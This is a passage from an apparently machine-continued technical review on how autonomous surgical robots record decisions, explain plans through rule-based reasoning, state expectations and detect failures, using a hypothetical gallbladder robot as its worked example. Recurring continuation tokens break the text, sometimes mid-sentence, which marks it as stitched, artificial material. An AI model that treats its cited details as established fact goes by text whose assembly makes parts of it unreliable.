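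Newer systems do much better. In *Sensorium*, Mazza, Rodriguez and Speidel (2026) present recording software for surgical robots and report on 1,516 recordings, some of them from live pigs. They synchronised the computers' clocks over the network and paired each camera frame with the nearest robot reading. In every group of recordings, at least 95% of the pairs had timestamps within 17.7 milliseconds of each other. The clip applier would move less than 0.1 mm in that time.

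Timestamps that are close together can still be misleading if the camera system stamps an image some time after taking it. *MV-dVRK* (2026) describes a platform on which one hardware signal triggers all six image sensors, so their pictures show the same instant. Recognising the anatomy also takes time, so the decision record should give the time of the image as well as the time of the decision, as it does for belief 1.

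### How records fail

A record has gaps if part of the robot can act without writing to it. The arm's own controller might stop the clip applier at a joint limit, as happened in the fourth rabbit. If the controller doesn't report this, the record shows a decision to clip and an arm that stopped short, but not why it stopped. The explainer might then attribute the stop to the nearest recorded event, such as a small drop in confidence, and give the surgeon a false reason. Testers can look for such gaps by triggering every function that can start, change or stop a movement, and checking that each one leaves an entry.

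Hospitals can't fill these gaps themselves. Makers of commercial surgical robots restrict access to internal data, so Weerasinghe and colleagues track the surgeon's hands and feet with external sensors. Their measurements came close to the robot's own motion data on an open research robot, where they could check the results. The method suits teleoperation, in which the surgeon's hands produce the movements. But external sensors can't detect the options that an autonomous robot's planner rejected, so only the maker can build in a record of its decisions.

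Rejected options are easily lost even when the maker keeps a record. Winfield and colleagues' draft standard has a field for each decision, but the reason is optional and there is no separate field for rejected options. It suggests recording motor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10, which would be too slow for surgery because a 4-second approach to the duct could pass without an image. Koeman and colleagues log the conditions that held but not those that failed, and they leave "why not" questions for later work.

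A robot can also keep a belief after it has lost the evidence for it. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot that stored captions of what it saw. When someone asked for a soda machine, it led them to a water fountain because it had captioned the fountain "silver machine". The memory system in *Learning to Live* (2026), built from a day of video from a robot in an office building, guards against this by linking each description to a time and to the images it came from.

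For the gallbladder robot, an entry such as "Structure A: cystic duct, 0.97" is of little use without the image. If the patient turned out to have a bile duct injury, nobody could tell whether the network had misidentified a clearly visible structure or blood had hidden the duct. Misidentification would mean the network needed retraining, whereas a hidden duct would mean the robot needed a rule to stop until the surgeon had cleared the view.

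## Answering what the robot is doing, why, and why not something else

A decision record stores the reasons for an action, but the robot still has to turn them into an answer. A robot that plans with explicit rules can do this by searching for the rules that allowed, required or ruled out the action.

### Naming what the robot is doing

A surgical robot's motors may receive hundreds of commands a second, so the robot has to group them before it can describe them. Researchers who model operations group movements into a hierarchy. A gesture is one purposeful movement of an instrument, such as placing a clip. Gestures make up steps, such as dividing the cystic duct, and steps make up phases, such as clipping and cutting. Planning researchers usually call a gesture an action. *Inductive learning of answer set programs for autonomous surgical task planning* (Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini) defines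 an action as an elementary motion with a meaning attached, such as which arm makes it and with which tool.

| Level | What the gallbladder robot could report at one moment |
|---|---|
| Phase | Clipping and cutting |
| Step | Dividing the cystic duct |
| Gesture | Placing the third clip, on the gallbladder side |
| Motion | Moving the clip applier 12 mm to the left |

Unlike the robot in the rabbit experiments, a robot that plans with rules doesn't have to estimate its phase from video. Its planner first chooses an action, such as "place the third clip", and then works out the motion, so the software can label every motor command with its gesture, step and phase. The label only records what the robot planned to do, so it would still be "placing the third clip" if the clip slid off the duct.

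The robot also has to choose how much detail to give. Sridharan (2023), in *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics*, describes robots that plan at two levels of detail and can report at either. One robot's short plan for fetching a cup is to go to the kitchen, pick up the cup, return to the study and put it down. When asked for more detail, the robot names the part of the kitchen it moved to and adds that it picked up the cup by the handle.

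The gallbladder robot could match the level of detail in the surgeon's question. When it speaks unasked, it could give the broadest description that tells the surgeon something new. A surgeon who has been watching learns nothing from "Clipping and cutting," but one who looked away to deal with bleeding may need "The duct is divided, and I am starting on the artery." Before a cut, the robot should always name the gesture and the structure.

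### Rules for clipping and cutting

To explain why it made a gesture, the robot needs a planner whose reasoning it can inspect. Answer set programming is one way to build such a planner. The programmer specifies what the robot can do, what it must never do and what each action changes, but not the order of the actions. A general-purpose program called a solver then searches for a plan that satisfies all these rules.

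These simplified rules cover the cystic duct, which needs clips at positions 1, 2 and 3.

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `0 {clip(P,T) : position(P); cut(duct,T)} 1 :- step(T).` | At each step, the robot may place one clip, cut the duct or do nothing |
| `closed(P,T+1) :- clip(P,T).` | A clip placed at a position closes the duct there by the next step |
| `closed(P,T+1) :- closed(P,T).` | A closed position stays closed |
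| `divided(duct,T+1) :- cut(duct,T).` | Cutting the duct divides it |
| `:- clip(P,T), not critical_view(T).` | Never place a clip without believing that the critical view is present |
| `:- cut(duct,T), position(P), not closed(P,T).` | Never cut while any position lacks a closed clip |
| `:- not divided(duct,end).` | The duct must be divided at the end |

The symbol `:-` means "if". A rule with nothing to the left of this symbol forbids the combination on its right. The solver looks for an answer set, a collection of statements that obeys every rule and contains nothing the rules don't support. *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (2022) describes the robot as one that "only believes that which it is forced to believe".

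The solver finds no answer set with fewer than four steps, because the robot needs three steps to place the clips and one to cut. With four steps, it finds six plans, because the three clips must come before the cut but can be placed in any order. If the surgeon asks the robot why it began with clip 1, the robot should answer that no rule required it to.

Meli and colleagues explain that `not a` means only that the robot doesn't believe *a*, which is weaker than believing that *a* is false. The critical-view rule uses `not`, so it blocks the clip if a fogged lens keeps the robot from forming the belief it needs. But if a programmer adds `:- clip(P,T), stone(P,T).` to forbid clipping over a gallstone, that rule won't stop a robot that has never looked for stones, because the robot has no belief about them.

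### The ring-transfer experiments

The European project Autonomous Robotic Surgery, based at the University of Verona, used rules of this kind to control a real surgical robot. In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020) had the robot perform ring transfer, an exercise in which trainee surgeons move coloured rings onto pegs of the same colour. Each of the robot's two arms could reach only its own side of the board, so the arms had to pass some rings to each other in the middle. Other rings sat on the wrong pegs and blocked them.

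The system had three parts. The planner contained six actions, such as grasping a ring or extracting it from a peg, with the conditions and effects of each. It also contained rules, such as never moving a ring before extracting it from its peg. The second part turned each planned movement into a path, based on 15 demonstrations by three people. The third part translated camera and arm data into statements for the planner, such as "arm 1 can reach the red ring", and monitored for failures.

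When the robot failed to grasp the yellow ring, the third part reported a fallen ring and the planner made a new plan. In another scene, rings occupied the coloured pegs, and the planner first placed one temporarily on a grey peg. The solver derived this step from the goal and the prohibitions, without a rule that specified it, so even the programmers might have wanted to ask why.

The system built by Ginesi and colleagues showed a human observer the robot's current beliefs, its planned actions and the reason for a failure, in near-plain English. The observer could see what the robot was doing and what came next, but the system had no procedure for answering questions. It was explainable only in the sense that a person could read the display, because the paper reports no test of whether observers understood it.

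Planning took between 0.108 and 0.133 seconds in the three test scenes, and 1.78 seconds when all four rings had to change arms. Requiring the planner to prefer nearer rings as well raised these times to 0.424 seconds in one test scene and 8.636 seconds in the four-ring case. *A cognitive framework for surgical task automation*, a short companion paper by Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, reports that the planner handled each of 1,000 simulated scenes within 10 seconds.

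The later study by Meli and colleagues had less favourable results. It also used 1,000 simulated scenes and allowed 200 seconds for each plan. With hand-written rules and one action at a time, the planner found no plan in six scenes. These rules described the effects of actions more realistically, as lasting until something ended them, which may explain some of the difference. Planning was much faster when both arms could act at once. Designers therefore can't assume that a fast planner will stay fast after someone improves its rules.

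The same group then turned to soft tissue. In *Autonomous tissue retraction with a biomechanically informed logic based framework* (Meli, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot lifted a sheet of tissue to expose a target underneath. One rule forbade pulling upwards once the estimated force passed a limit, so the planner then had to move the tissue sideways or find a new grip. *Deliberation in autonomous robotic surgery* (Tagliabue, Meli and colleagues) extended the method to a real robot working on silicone.

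### Robots that answer questions

Sridharan, who co-wrote the paper that set out the four abilities of an explaining agent, built the missing procedures. The robots he describes arrange objects on a table. When asked, they describe their plan or explain why they took an action, why they didn't take another, or why they hold a belief.

The procedure for "why" looks at what the action made possible later. Applied to the third clip, it works like this:

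1. List the actions that come after the clip. Here there is one, cutting the duct.
2. Find the rules that could forbid those actions. One forbids cutting while any position lacks a closed clip.
3. Look for a condition that would have triggered the rule before the clip but no longer does afterwards. Position 3 was open before the clip and closed after it.
4. Put the condition and the later action into a sentence: "I have to cut the duct, and its gallbladder side was still open."

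The last action in a plan doesn't enable a later one, so the robot has to explain it by citing the goal itself. To explain what allowed the robot to place the clip, the software works backward through the rules and finds that the robot believed the critical view was present.

If the surgeon then asks why the robot believes that, the software finds the rules that lead to this belief and checks which of their conditions the robot also believes. It does the same for each of those conditions until no more rules apply. When several chains of reasons support the belief, Sridharan's software uses one of the shortest. The gallbladder robot should instead choose a chain that the surgeon can check on the screen, even if it is longer.

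Such a chain often ends in a camera observation. One of Sridharan's robots explained its belief that a red cube had been below a blue one by saying it had observed this at the start. For the belief that structure A is the cystic duct, the chain ends at the label from the anatomy network, and the rules cannot explain why the network produced it.

The robot's answers can also leave out uncertainty. Sridharan's architecture passes an observation to the rules as a plain fact once its probability is high enough. If the network labels a tube "cystic duct" with 0.96 confidence, the rules then treat it as the cystic duct, and the robot's answers sound certain. The gallbladder robot should therefore look up the confidence in its decision record before it answers, and point out any low-confidence step in its reasoning.

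Sridharan tested the procedures on 40 arrangements of real objects, with five goals for each and four questions about each plan, for a total of 800 questions. Another 800 questions covered simulated scenes. When the robot had learned the rules it needed, 95.3% of the facts in its "why" answers about real scenes belonged there, and the answers included 95.3% of the facts they should have. For "why not" answers, the figures were 96.6% and 100%. These scores compare the robot's answers with those its designer expected. The test shows that the search finds the right facts, but no participants judged whether the answers helped them, so it doesn't show that a surgeon could use them in time.

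### Why not clip the artery first?

Sridharan's software answers a "why not" question by looking for a rule that forbids the action in the current situation. One robot explained that it hadn't put a block on a tennis ball because the ball's surface was irregular. This method is fast, but it only works if the action was impossible at that moment. The surgeon may instead suggest an action that the rules allow but that leads to a worse plan, or leaves the robot with no plan at all several steps later.

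Contrastive replanning handles these cases. The robot adds the surgeon's suggestion to its rules as a requirement, plans again, and compares the new plan with the original. As with the dry run, the robot must not send any of this to its arms.

Suppose the surgeon asks, at the first hold point, "Why not clip the artery first?" The robot adds a rule that the first clip must go on the artery and leaves everything else open. The solver can then find the best version of the surgeon's idea, which makes the comparison with the robot's own plan fair. If the question could mean two things, the robot should ask which one the surgeon means, as Sridharan's robots do when an instruction could refer to several objects.

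In this invented case, the duct lies in front of the artery. To reach the artery first, the robot has to turn the gallbladder aside and later turn it back. Dividing the duct first clears the way to the artery. The planner counts one point per second, plus 20 points for every millimetre by which the clip applier comes closer than 8 mm to the main bile duct.

| | Duct first | Artery first |
|---|---|---|
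| Six clips, 30 seconds each | 180 | 180 |
| Two cuts, 20 seconds each | 40 | 40 |
| Two turns of the gallbladder, 15 seconds each | 0 | 30 |
| Closest distance to the main bile duct | 9 mm | 4 mm |
| Points for closeness | 0 | 80 |
| **Total points** | **220** | **330** |

The surgeon's sequence scores 110 points worse, and 80 of those points come from working close to the main bile duct. The answer should start with the distance to the duct: "Artery first is possible, but the clip applier would pass 4 mm from the main bile duct instead of 9 mm. This sequence would also take 30 seconds longer." Turning the gallbladder also changes the view, so the robot would have to ask for approval again.

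The answer leaves out the points because they depend on weights chosen by a designer, who decided that a millimetre of clearance is worth 20 seconds. The surgeon may disagree, so the answer gives the distance and the time for the surgeon to weigh independently. If the surgeon still prefers to start with the artery, perhaps because it has begun to ooze, the robot already has that plan.

Now suppose scar tissue has drawn the ducts together, so the clip applier would pass 2 mm from the main bile duct, and a rule requires at least 3 mm. The solver finds no plan that starts with the artery. To find out why, the software drops one rule at a time and solves again. It finds a plan only when it drops the 3 mm rule. The robot can then answer, "The clip applier would pass 2 mm from the main bile duct, and the limit is 3 mm." If no single rule is responsible, the software has to try dropping pairs of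 rules, which takes longer.

The robot can use this method only when it has enough time. Comparing plans requires the solver to find the best plan, not just any plan, and in the ring-transfer experiments a preference for nearer rings made planning several times slower. The surgeon in the earlier example had only 4 seconds before the clip applier arrived. "Why not" questions therefore suit hold points, where the robot is waiting anyway. The robot could also prepare answers in advance for the obvious alternatives, such as the opposite order or another clip position.

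### Explaining only the difference

A full answer to the artery question would include the clip times, cut times, turns and distances, but the surgeon already knows most of this. Model reconciliation is a method from *explainable planning* research for choosing what to include. It builds on the observation that people judge a robot's plan by their own understanding of the task. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that an agent often plans with a model of its surroundings that the user cannot see. According to *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), an explanation based on the robot's own model works only for someone who knows that model intimately.

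In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its own model and an estimate of the person's model. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one under that model too, and explains only those corrections.

Suppose the surgeon, unlike the robot, believes that the artery is freely accessible and expects each clip to take 20 seconds, not 30. Both orders would then total 160 penalty points, so the robot's choice looks arbitrary. Correcting only the clip time raises both totals to 220, so the orders remain tied. Correcting only the anatomy leaves duct first at 160 and raises artery first to 270, which makes the robot's choice of duct first better. The robot only needs to say, "The duct lies in front of the artery here."

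This saves time when the surgeon has little of it, but the robot has to guess what the surgeon believes. It can partly infer this from the question, the surgeon's earlier approvals and the usual anatomy. If it wrongly assumes that the surgeon has noticed the position of the duct, it will leave out the fact the surgeon needed.

The method also assumes the robot's model is correct, which is dangerous when the robot may have misread the anatomy. A disagreement may be the first sign that the robot has identified the wrong tube, so it should present the difference as something to check, outline both structures on the screen, and accept a correction from the surgeon.

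The robot can sometimes avoid the need to explain. Sridharan mentions planners that favour decisions people find easier to understand. If starting with the artery took only 5 seconds longer and the surgeon expected that order, following it would probably be better than explaining a different one, because the surgeon's ability to predict the next movement would matter more than the lost time.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

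All these procedures assume that the rules are right. An answer can follow correctly from the rules and still justify a harmful action if a rule is wrong or missing.

Textbooks leave out much of the knowledge surgeons rely on because every surgeon has it. A surgeon told to clip the cystic duct knows that a small bulge may be a gallstone, and that the stone should be eased back towards the gallbladder before clipping. The rules in the earlier table don't cover stones. If the robot clips over one, the clip may not close, or the stone may move into the main bile duct. If the surgeon asked beforehand why it was safe to clip there, the robot would correctly answer that the critical view is present and the duct is narrow enough, but it wouldn't mention the stone.

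An incomplete explanation that sounds complete is more dangerous than no explanation if it leads the surgeon to believe the robot has considered everything. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the screen shows that something is missing.

In *Inductive learning of surgical task knowledge from intra-operative expert feedback*, Meli, Bombieri and colleagues gave a simulated ring-transfer robot no knowledge of extraction, the action that takes a ring off a peg. After grasping a yellow ring that was still on a peg, the robot proposed moving it straight to the yellow peg, because its rules did not require it to take the ring off first.

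When Sridharan removed five rules from the robot's knowledge, 49% of its plans for real scenes were incorrect, and only 76.3% of the facts in its "why" answers belonged there. After the robot learned the missing rules, 95.3% of the facts belonged, though its sentences had been just as fluent before.

The robot should also store the origin of each limit with the rule that uses it, so that an investigator can tell a measured limit from a guess. In the tissue-lifting experiments of Tagliabue and colleagues, for example, the force limit was 0.3 newtons. The researchers ran 425 simulated attempts, found a median force of 0.15 newtons and doubled it. That is a reasonable starting point for an experiment on silicone, but it doesn't show how much force living tissue can stand. If a robot truthfully cited this limit as its reason for no longer pulling, a surgeon might assume that tissue tears above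 it.

### Finding and repairing the gaps

A robot can detect some gaps in its own knowledge. *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* treats the failure to find any answer set as a sign of missing or wrong knowledge. Sridharan's robots also start learning when an action has an unexpected result. One robot failed to lift a cup, observed that the cup was heavy and its arm was light, and learned not to try lifting a heavy cup with a light arm. In 20 runs with five rules missing, 69% of the rules such a robot learned were correct, or 96% if unnecessary conditions weren't counted as errors.

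Neither signal would help with the gallstone, because the solver finds a plan without difficulty and the unexpected result comes only after the clip has closed. A robot that handles cups can learn from failure, but a surgical robot has to learn most of its rules before it operates on a patient.

The robot could learn its rules from recorded operations, where surgeons apply their common sense without stating it. Meli and colleagues used software that searches for the shortest rules consistent with a set of examples. The software found rules for every action from four incomplete runs of ring transfer, and some were shorter than the hand-written ones. The planner failed to find a plan in only one run with the final learned rules, compared with six scenes with the hand-written rules.

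Three of the first learned rules, however, kept the planner from finding plans in some scenes, and the researchers had to remove them and run the learning again. In a variant where the examples left out what had not happened, the software learned that an arm is at a ring if it holds the ring a moment later. This rule often predicts correctly, but it reverses cause and effect. A robot that used it to explain itself would say that it had reached the duct because it was about to clip the duct. Someone therefore has to check that learned rules both produce good plans and make sense as reasons.

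A supervisor can also supply missing rules by rejecting a bad proposal and entering the right action. In the experiment with the missing extraction rule, the robot asked for approval before every action. The user rejected the impossible move and typed in the command to extract the ring. The software then deleted its rules for moving to a peg because they had produced the bad proposal, but it had too few examples to learn replacements. When moving to the peg became the right action, the robot could not suggest it, so the user had to command that as well. After this second example, the software learned the correct rule. Each round of learning took at most about 6 seconds.

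Meli and Fiorini (2025) tried this on a larger scale in *Inductive Learning of Robot Task Knowledge from Raw Data*. They began with rules that software had learned from three recordings, and had a user supervise three simulated tasks with 42 actions in total. The user rejected the robot's proposal 13 times, and relearning took a median of 2.81 seconds. The rules' average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.88 to 0.93. But the median score for the rules about when an arm is at a ring fell from 1.00 to 0.29, because the robot had seen too few examples of an arm moving away.

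These results support collecting corrections in a simulator, but not rewriting rules during an operation. A surgeon who had to reject almost a third of the robot's proposals would do better to operate by hand. Changing a rule mid-operation would also leave the surgeon supervising a robot that nobody has tested in its current form. The gallbladder robot should instead obey each rejection and record it. After the operation, the maker can revise the rules, test them on many simulated patients and release them as an update.

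Meli and Fiorini describe execution under this kind of supervision as safe, apart from human error. That exception is important in surgery because the method depends on the supervisor noticing every bad proposal, and automation bias makes that less likely.

Surgeons can also read the rules before anyone uses the robot. Meli and Fiorini's hand-written description of ring transfer has 23 rules, not counting two general ones about how things persist over time. A few surgeons could review a list that long in an afternoon and say what else they would check before each action. One of them would probably suggest checking for gallstones. Clipping and cutting in living patients would need many more rules, but the surgeons could start with those that permit an irreversible action. At the hold point, the robot could then list the conditions it has checked, such as "Critical view present, duct 4 mm wide,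 no stone seen." The list should be short and in a fixed order, because a missing item is easier to notice there than in a fluent sentence.

Progress towards real operations has been slow. Meli (2026), in *Surgical Task Planning and Learning*, presents the Verona methods for planning with answer set programming and for learning rules from recorded tasks, and still uses ring transfer as the example. Other researchers now combine rules with learning. Furnari (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Soft-Tissue Minimal Invasive Surgery*, joins learned surgical skills with adaptive reasoning and demonstrates the combination on artificial tissue. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) credits the Verona tissue-lifting planners with making surgical knowledge explicit, but proposes learning and adaptive control for the same task. Learning from examples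 can capture habits that no one thought to write down, such as easing a stone out of the way, but the robot may then do the right thing without a rule it could cite as the reason.

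## Stating what the robot expects and noticing when it is wrong

A robot that cannot cite a rule for a movement can still predict what the movement will do. That prediction may be the most useful part of an explanation, because the surgeon can compare it with what happens in the patient without checking the reasoning behind it. A surgeon cannot review a neural network's arithmetic, or even a long chain of rules, while a clip applier is approaching a duct, but can see afterward whether the clip has closed across the whole duct.

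The surgeon can sometimes object to a prediction before the robot acts. Suppose the robot predicts that the gallbladder will swing freely once the duct is cut, but the surgeon can see a band of scar holding the gallbladder in place. The robot has evidently missed the scar, and the surgeon can stop the robot without knowing why it made the mistake.

### The parts of an expectation

An expectation is only usable if people can tell when it has failed. "The clip should hold" doesn't qualify, because it gives no time to look and no way to recognise a failure. A usable expectation states an effect, a time, a tolerance and a confidence. The decision record for the third clip had all of these except a tolerance. In full, its expectation could look like this:

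| Part | Entry | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The clip closes across the full width of the duct, 6 mm beyond clip 2 | Nobody knows what to look for |
| Time | Within 7.7 seconds of the decision | A jammed clip applier just looks slow |
| Tolerance | Up to 1 mm either side of the planned point, with no part of the duct outside the clip | Every small deviation counts as a failure, or none does |
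| Confidence | 0.96 | A doubtful clip looks like a routine one |

The tolerance should come from the task. The scissors need 5 mm between clips 2 and 3, and the robot has planned a gap of 6 mm, so the clip can land 1 mm too close and still leave room for the scissors. The surgeon may only need to hear "Clip should cover the whole duct," but the monitoring software also needs the planned gap and the tolerance.

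A laboratory robot already uses most of this form. In *AGRO-SUVIDE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a da Vinci research robot removed bits of foam from a sticky gel to simulate clearing dead tissue from a wound. Lifting a fragment counts as finished when the gripper has risen at least 29 mm. Cutting counts as finished when the strand of gel is no longer visible in the image and the arm has moved at least 20 mm. The software derived these conditions from one demonstration in which an expert removed three fragments. It also set a deadline for each movement, based on the longest time the movement took in the demonstration plus a margin. The conditions show whether a step worked, but they don't include an estimate of how likely it was to work.

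### Where the predictions come from

A rule-based planner already contains simple predictions, such as the rule that a clip closes the duct where it is placed. These predictions take almost no work to produce, but they don't specify a time, tolerance or confidence, so engineers have to add these from measurements. They also cover only the effects that a programmer thought to write down.

Physical simulation can predict how far tissue will move and how much force that will take. The Autonomous Robotic Surgery project had used simulation to check plans in advance and generate training data. *The Cognitive Architecture* (Tagliabue and Bombieri, 2026) also describes using it as a nominal trace, a reference for how the task should go if the robot's assumptions about the anatomy are correct. In the framework built by Tagliabue and colleagues, the robot carries out a patient-specific plan while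 a preoperative biomechanical model estimates the force on the tissue. A monitoring module checks the model as the task proceeds.

Suppose such a simulation predicts that a pull will move the gallbladder 15 mm, but it moves only 5 mm. Scar tissue may be holding it, or the simulated tissue may be too soft. The mismatch alone doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

The preview that Cho and colleagues suggest, on a virtual copy of the robot and the patient, is still a proposal in bone and brain surgery, but narrower previews already work in the laboratory. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), the STAR robot predicted where its suturing tool would collide with the bowel and discarded unusable plans before the operator saw them. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes placing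 a virtual tool tip in a three-dimensional image of the tissue and trying several positions and angles for each stitch. These previews check whether the tool fits, which is easier than predicting how the tissue will deform when the tool touches it.

The newest method is to train a neural network to predict what the camera will show next. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a network that generates future images and robot movements together. They trained it first on surgical video with no record of the robot's movements, then on 10,000 simulated demonstrations. The network plans 16 movements, the robot carries out the first four, and the network plans again from new camera images. It succeeded in 77.8% of attempts across four simulated tasks, compared with 63.5% without the video training.

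This robot predicts images every time it plans, but its software discards them as soon as it has the movements. Designers could show the images to the surgeon or compare them with what the camera then records. However, a predicted image can look real and still be wrong. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, point out that models of surgical video can represent cause and effect poorly even when their images are realistic.

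Surgeons have seen very little of this. STAR's operators chose between suture plans on a screen, and the spine system displays a planned screw path. Both show the robot's planned movements but not how the tissue will respond. No published study seems to have tested whether surgeons catch more errors when they can see a predicted outcome.

### Detecting a mismatch

The simplest monitor compares one measurement with one limit. After each stitch, STAR took a new image of the bowel. If the tissue had moved more than 3 mm from where the plan assumed it was, the robot prompted the operator to start a new plan. Otherwise it suggested keeping the old one. A surgeon can easily understand this check, but it only covers a failure that somebody anticipated. STAR did not detect missed stitches, so the operator had to spot them and repeat them with a small adjustment. The robot still completed more than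 83% of the suturing autonomously, compared with the 57.8% that Saeidi and colleagues report for their earlier system for open surgery.

Huang and colleagues tried to catch failures that nobody had listed in advance. They trained a network only on successful demonstrations, so it learned how the image normally changes when the robot makes a given movement. The detector takes four recent images and the next four commanded movements, scores how unusual the resulting image is, and raises an alarm if the score is above a set limit.

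The detector was tested on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The runs covered 20 kinds of failure in four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot working with artificial materials. Other ways of raising an alarm were tested on the same runs.

| What triggers the alarm | Failed runs caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual change, camera on the instrument's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
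| Unusual change, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |
| Difference from a single predicted image, wrist camera | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Uncertainty of the image prediction, wrist camera | 4.1% | 0% |
| Disagreement among three copies of the robot's controller | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Judgement of a general vision-language model, wrist camera | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The first and third rows use the same network, so the difference between them comes from the scoring. An expectation needs a tolerance because tissue can move in many normal ways. A monitor that allows only a single predicted image treats harmless variation as an error, and its error limit then has to be set so high that it misses real failures.

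The camera's position mattered almost as much. The wrist camera's detector caught 18 of 20 insecure needle grips, and the fixed camera's caught none. Keyhole surgery normally uses a separate camera that films the instruments from a distance, so the fixed-camera result may better indicate what the gallbladder robot could achieve.

On the wrist camera, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. When an object started in an unfamiliar place, the alarm took 3.44 seconds, which would use up most of the 4-second intervention window at the cystic duct. Faster computers may not help much, because much of the delay can come from waiting for an error to become visible. *RoboMonitor* (2026), which describes a monitor for robots that sort tools and pack reels, reports that each check takes about 0.2 seconds.

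### What the robot should do and say after a mismatch

When a result differs from what the robot expected, the surgeon needs to know how it differs and what state the robot has left the patient in. For example, the robot could say, "Clip 3 should cover the whole duct, but it misses the lower edge. I have stopped and have not cut the duct." The robot should also outline the uncovered edge on the screen so that the surgeon can check whether the clip has failed.

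The robot shouldn't name a cause it hasn't established. The detector built by Huang and colleagues produces a score that can't distinguish a slipped clip from blood on the lens, so an accurate message would be "The picture does not match what I expected after the last movement," shown with the images from before and after that movement. The team hopes to make the detector report the category of failure in future work.

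The robot should report a missed deadline differently from an incorrect result, because the surgeon has a different decision to make. If the clip has not closed after 7.7 seconds, the applier may have jammed, and the surgeon has to decide whether to withdraw it. If the clip has closed across only half the duct, the surgeon has to decide whether to remove the clip or add another.

When a step fails its check, the robot built by Jin and colleagues moves to a slightly different starting position and repeats the step, up to five attempts. That works well on gel, but on a duct a second attempt could crush tissue that the first has already damaged, so the gallbladder robot should stop after one failed clip. It could retry a harmless movement, such as taking a new grip, but it should tell the surgeon about the retries, because a third failed grip may mean that the tissue is more fragile or more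 firmly attached than the robot assumed.

### Asking for help before a failure

A robot can also use its expectations earlier, by handing work to the surgeon when it expects to do badly. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2019) tested this on pig fat in *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)*. STAR cut along a marked pattern with an electric cutting tool while blood covered part of it. The researchers measured how accurately the robot and a human operator each followed the pattern. They used these measurements to build a confidence model for each and a function that divided control between the robot and the operator.

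Maryland Today's *Tag-team Robot Surgery* reports that the robot was steadier and more accurate on simple cuts but could not work out where to cut when there was a lot of blood, whereas the surgeon could rely on judgement. Sharing control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's working time to 44% of that for manual cutting.

The same group applied the idea to closing the vaginal cuff, the opening left at the top of the vagina after a surgeon removes the uterus. STAR predicted whether each planned stitch would succeed. It placed the stitch itself when it was confident, and otherwise asked the operator whether to adjust the position. On artificial tissue, 94.74% of the predictions were correct. With an additional 25% human intervention, the robot placed 98.1% of the stitches accurately, compared with 85.4% when it worked alone.

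The 94.74% is less impressive than it sounds, because if about 85% of stitches succeed anyway, software that always predicted success would be right about 85% of the time. The improvement from 85.4% to 98.1% is better evidence, because it shows the robot asked for help on many of the stitches that needed it.

Kam and colleagues later traced part of the problem to the planner, which had ignored collisions between the tool and the tissue and, by their count, had failed on 13 of 52 planned stitches. Their new planner searches for a position that avoids collisions, so the robot should need help less often, but they still required a person to approve every step of every stitch. Because requests for help can compensate for a weak planner, designers should look for patterns in them before accepting them as a permanent part of the surgeon's job.

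In the cutting study, as with the spine drill, the operator shared control of the tool rather than just watching. Cho and colleagues, who cite both STAR studies, say that communicating a robot's confidence is critical but underdeveloped.

### Whether the confidence means anything

A stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the robot is right. This match is called calibration. If the robot gives 1,000 clips a confidence of 0.96, about 960 of them should close as expected. If only 900 do, the robot is overconfident, and engineers can correct it by having it report 0.90 in those cases.

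Checking a predicted success rate of 0.96 takes a lot of data. Even if the true rate is exactly 96%, the number of successes in 100 clips will usually fall between about 92 and 99. With 1,000 clips, it will usually fall between 948 and 972, which narrows the range to about 95% to 97%. A maker who has tested a few dozen clips can't tell the surgeon much about how reliable the 0.96 figure is.

Good calibration on average can also hide a dangerous error. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clips are placed in patients with healthy gallbladders, and 98% of those succeed. The other 100 are placed in patients with badly inflamed gallbladders, and 78% of those succeed. The total is 882 + 78 = 960 successes, so a robot that reports 0.96 for every clip is perfectly calibrated overall. But it overstates its chance of success by 18 percentage points in the inflamed cases, where a watchful surgeon is most needed.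 Makers should test calibration separately for difficult anatomy, poor visibility and each type of action. The same problem can arise within a single image. Cho and colleagues mention a method, tested on virtual tumour removal, that shows how confidence in the image alignment varies across the operating field.

An alarm limit needs calibrating too. Huang and colleagues used conformal calibration, which requires only successful runs. They recorded 19 of these for each task and set the limit at the highest score reached in any of them. A new successful run under the same conditions is as likely as each of the other 19 to have the highest score, so the chance that it exceeds the limit and causes a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

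By the same argument, a 1% limit on false alarms requires at least 99 successful runs. The guarantee applies to a whole run, not to each step, and it holds only if the new run resembles the old ones. A patient with unusual anatomy breaks that assumption, so the surgeon could get more false alarms in operations that are already difficult.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of the robot's steps go wrong, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of the steps that go right. In 10,000 steps:

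- 100 steps go wrong, and the monitor catches 95 of them.
- 9,900 steps go right, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 495 of them.
- The surgeon gets 590 alarms, of which 95 are real. That is 16%.

An operation with six clips and two cuts has eight steps, so 10,000 steps amount to 1,250 operations. About one operation in three would include at least one false alarm, if the alarms occur independently. A real alarm would occur about once in 13 operations. Making the robot safer would lower the share of alarms that are real. If only 0.1% of steps went wrong, that share would be less than 2%.

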